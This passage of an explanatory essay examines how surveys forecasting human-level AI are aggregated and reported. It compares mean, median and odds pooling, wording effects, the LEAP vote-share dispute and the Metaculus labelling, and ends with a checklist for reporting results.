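The combined forecast hardly moved when Adamczewski replaced the survey organisers' fitted curves with ones that pass through all three points each researcher gave. The organisers had fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable settings, which can match two points exactly but usually not three. Some of the fits were terrible. One researcher gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. Replacing the curves probably made little difference because most of the original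 fits were acceptable.

Choosing between the mean and the median of people's probabilities has a larger effect, though mostly not on the 50% date. For HLMI, Adamczewski's preferred method, which uses the median, gives nearly the same 50% year as the original method, which uses the mean. But the median curve starts lower, ends higher and is steeper in between, so it makes the group look more certain. He chose the median mainly for convenience and rates his confidence that it's an improvement as "very low".

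Taking the median can also undo a choice of weights. Suppose an analyst weights three groups equally and takes the median of their dates. The result is 2061 for Walsh's groups and 2030 for LEAP's eight-hour tasks, and each is the date a main expert group gave. Neither result would change if Walsh's readers had answered 2030 instead of 2039, or if LEAP's public had answered 2060 instead of 2037. An analyst who wants non-experts to have some influence on the date should average the groups' probabilities.

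Within a group of non-experts, though, the median has an advantage over the mean. *AIA Forecaster* compares the two on general forecasting questions, using an error score where lower is better. For superforecasters, the scores were almost the same, at 0.1123 for the mean and 0.1110 for the median. For the public, the mean scored 0.1586 and the median 0.1450. Switching to medians removed about a quarter of the gap between the groups, probably by reducing the effect of a few extreme answers. An analyst can therefore use the median within the public and then combine the groups with a weighted average, as in the calculation above.

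A third method averages odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. Adamczewski compares the methods using two forecasts of 1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is 5.5%, while the odds method gives about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, but the odds method gives 1.0%. The odds method gives more weight to confident forecasts, which helps if the forecasters know something but hurts if they are merely overconfident.

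The odds method doesn't work on the researchers' survey, because a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the whole result and many respondents gave one. When the method combines groups instead of individual answers, it makes little difference to the 50% date. If AI experts and readers each get half the weight, the date is exactly the same as when averaging probabilities, because the two groups' odds multiply to 1 in the same year that their probabilities add up to 100%. If readers get 10% or 25% of the weight, the odds method gives a date about half a year earlier.

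### Wording and format

Wording has the largest effect of all. The table compares it with the other choices.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Difference in 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve family, 2023 survey | Gamma | Passes through every point | Very small |
| Non-experts' weight, 2017 survey | 0% | 50% | 12 years |
| Answer format, 2023 survey | Fixed probabilities: 17 years away | Fixed years: 34 years away | 17 years |
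| Non-experts' weight, 2017 survey | 0% | 100% | 22 years |
| Tasks or occupations, 2023 survey | HLMI: 2047 | Full automation of labor: 2116 | 69 years |

The comparison is rough because the rows come from different surveys. But even replacing all the experts with readers of a news site changes the date less than a third as much as asking about occupations instead of tasks. Analysts who disagree about how much weight to give the public should first check that they are using the same question.

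Wording can matter even more for rare events. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, cites a survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of LEAP's authors replied that this is a special problem with measuring very low probabilities. That seems right, and it should affect a 50% date less.

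Adamczewski's merged estimate uses the answers about both tasks and occupations, so he had to decide how much weight to give each. There were 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so counting each answer once would have given tasks 69% of the weight. He resampled the occupation answers so that each question counted for half. His evidence that the earlier date, for HLMI, gets more coverage comes from 20 papers citing the survey. Seven of them reported at least one of the two dates, and of those, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date.

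Merging prevents that kind of selection, but it produces a date that neither question's respondents gave. If respondents understood "task" and "occupation" differently, the average of their answers isn't a forecast of any particular event. Showing both dates next to the merged one avoids this problem, but makes the headline result harder to quote.

### More than a single year

Adamczewski advises reporting two points on the curve, such as the years with a 20% and an 80% chance, rather than only the year with a 50% chance. His merged estimate gives 2048 and 2103. The original method gives 2031 and 2110 for HLMI, and 2051 and 2843 for full automation of labor. The 20% dates for the two events are only 20 years apart, while the 80% dates are more than seven centuries apart.

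Two points on the combined curve still don't show how much people disagree. The middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Opinion about full automation was even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%, so a combined forecast of about 50% for either year describes almost nobody's view.

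Earlier charts of the survey included a shaded band showing the 95% confidence interval for the average, which indicates how much the average might change if the organisers drew another sample of researchers. With a large sample, this band is narrow even when researchers disagree widely. Some readers may have taken it for the range of opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart.

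If the confidence intervals for experts and non-experts don't overlap, the two groups' averages probably differ, but many experts and non-experts may still agree with each other. A reader who sees two narrow intervals far apart could easily conclude that nearly all experts disagree with nearly all non-experts.

### Metaculus on a list of experts

Even a correct date can mislead if its label misdescribes who made the forecasts. One article claimed that experts, on the whole, expect human-level AI within the reader's lifetime, and listed Metaculus among the supporting forecasts. A critic objected that anybody can forecast on Metaculus. One of the article's writers agreed to make this clearer and suggested a footnote saying that most of the site's forecasters aren't domain experts but that its record compares well with that of many AI experts and superforecasters. The critic replied that a footnote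 wasn't enough, because readers who didn't know the site would believe the main text.

The writer had a good reason to include Metaculus, since a strong record justifies giving a forecast weight. But that record doesn't make the forecasters AI researchers, so the critic had a good reason to object to the label. The label can also hide a large difference between the two groups' forecasts. In Epoch AI's January 2023 review, the Metaculus median was 2039 and the researchers' was 2059. A reader who thinks both are expert forecasts may conclude that experts expect AGI in the 2040s.

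The critic's second objection was that the claim depends on what "human-level AI" means. If it means full automation of labor, the researchers' date was 2116, beyond the lifetime of most adults alive today. Someone checking the claim would have to know who the forecasters were and which event they were forecasting. Calling Metaculus "a forecasting site open to anyone" and putting the definition next to each date would have answered both objections.

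### A share of panelists reported as a probability

The dispute about LEAP's progress scenarios was over what the numbers measured. The first version of the report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress and a 28% chance of "slow" progress by 2030. These figures were actually predictions of the share of panelists who would choose each scenario as the best match.

Bouchard compares this to an election forecast. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win. The expected vote share and the probability of winning are different numbers, and nobody can work out one from the other without more information.

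titotal, who took up the criticism, distinguishes three questions. The first is how likely rapid progress is. The second is how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The third, which LEAP actually asked, is what share of the panel will choose "rapid". In an example adapted from his, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance:

- She thinks the panel would most often choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36%.
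- She expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 35%.
- If the organisers score the size of the error instead of its square, her best answer to the third question is 20%, because that is the share she expects in the more likely case.

So one belief can produce an answer of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so 35% is the best answer to the question it asked. Few people would work this out during a survey, especially since the scenario descriptions made the question more than three pages long. At least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal thinks many others probably did too, and particularly doubts that the general public understood it.

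The size of the mistake depends on how much the panelists agree in 2030. If they all judge correctly whether progress was rapid, the share choosing "rapid" will be 0% or 100%. Under squared-error scoring, the best forecast of that share then equals the probability of rapid progress, so the original wording would have been harmless. But panelists who disagree about AI today will probably still disagree in 2030 about how to describe it, and a split panel moves the best forecast away from that probability.

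If some respondents gave a probability and others a share of votes, a weighted average mixes the two, whatever the weights are. The proportion giving each kind of answer may also differ between experts and the public, so a gap between the groups could come from how they read the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question this way because it wants to score its forecasters, and people may never agree on whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. One of the researchers also argued that the question separates a stubborn person's own view from what that person expects other experts to say. titotal accepts that scoring is valuable but recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored. This would take respondents a little more time but give readers the number they want.

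The institute corrected its report by early December 2025, about three weeks after publishing it. It also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, but an automatically generated summary on the same page still contained the old claim of a "23% chance".

Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of experts gave a median forecast that AI would score at least 90% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030. This is another 23% in the report, and it is a share of experts, not the probability of such a score or a prediction of how a panel will vote.

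Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. In the "slow" one, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. This was the slowest option, so even someone who expected no AI progress would have to choose it. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both points suggest that a report should print the scenario's description next to the word "slow", because readers will interpret "28% slow" differently.

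### A checklist for reports

Karger and colleagues' study of AI's economic effects reports results separately for economists, AI industry staff, AI policy staff, superforecasters and the public. If they had published only a combined figure that weighted every respondent equally, the public would have had 72% of the weight, and readers could not have recovered the economists' views. Separate results are the most useful thing a report can include because they let readers apply their own weights.

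The checklist below uses the 2017 survey as an example. The 10% weight is there to show how to fill in the row.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact question, the answer format and the date | When computers can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human"; years chosen from a list for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%; January–February 2017 |
| Who is in each group and how they joined | Authors from two AI conferences; robotics authors and fellows; readers who followed a link in an article about AI |
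| How many people answered | 200, 101 and 548 (473 readers in the occupation results) |
| Each group's own date | 2061, 2065 and 2039 |
| A range for each group | 10% to 90%: 2035–2109, 2033–2118 and 2026–2060 |
| How the answers become one date | Median within each group, straight lines between the points, weighted average of probabilities across groups |
| The chosen weights, with reasons written down before seeing the dates | AI experts 90%, readers 10%, because the readers had no known forecasting record |
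| The combined date with the chosen weights | 2058 |
| The date under at least three other weightings | AI experts only: 2061; AI experts and readers at half each: 2049; one vote per person: 2046 |
| What the numbers measure | Years in which a group's median respondent reaches a stated probability |
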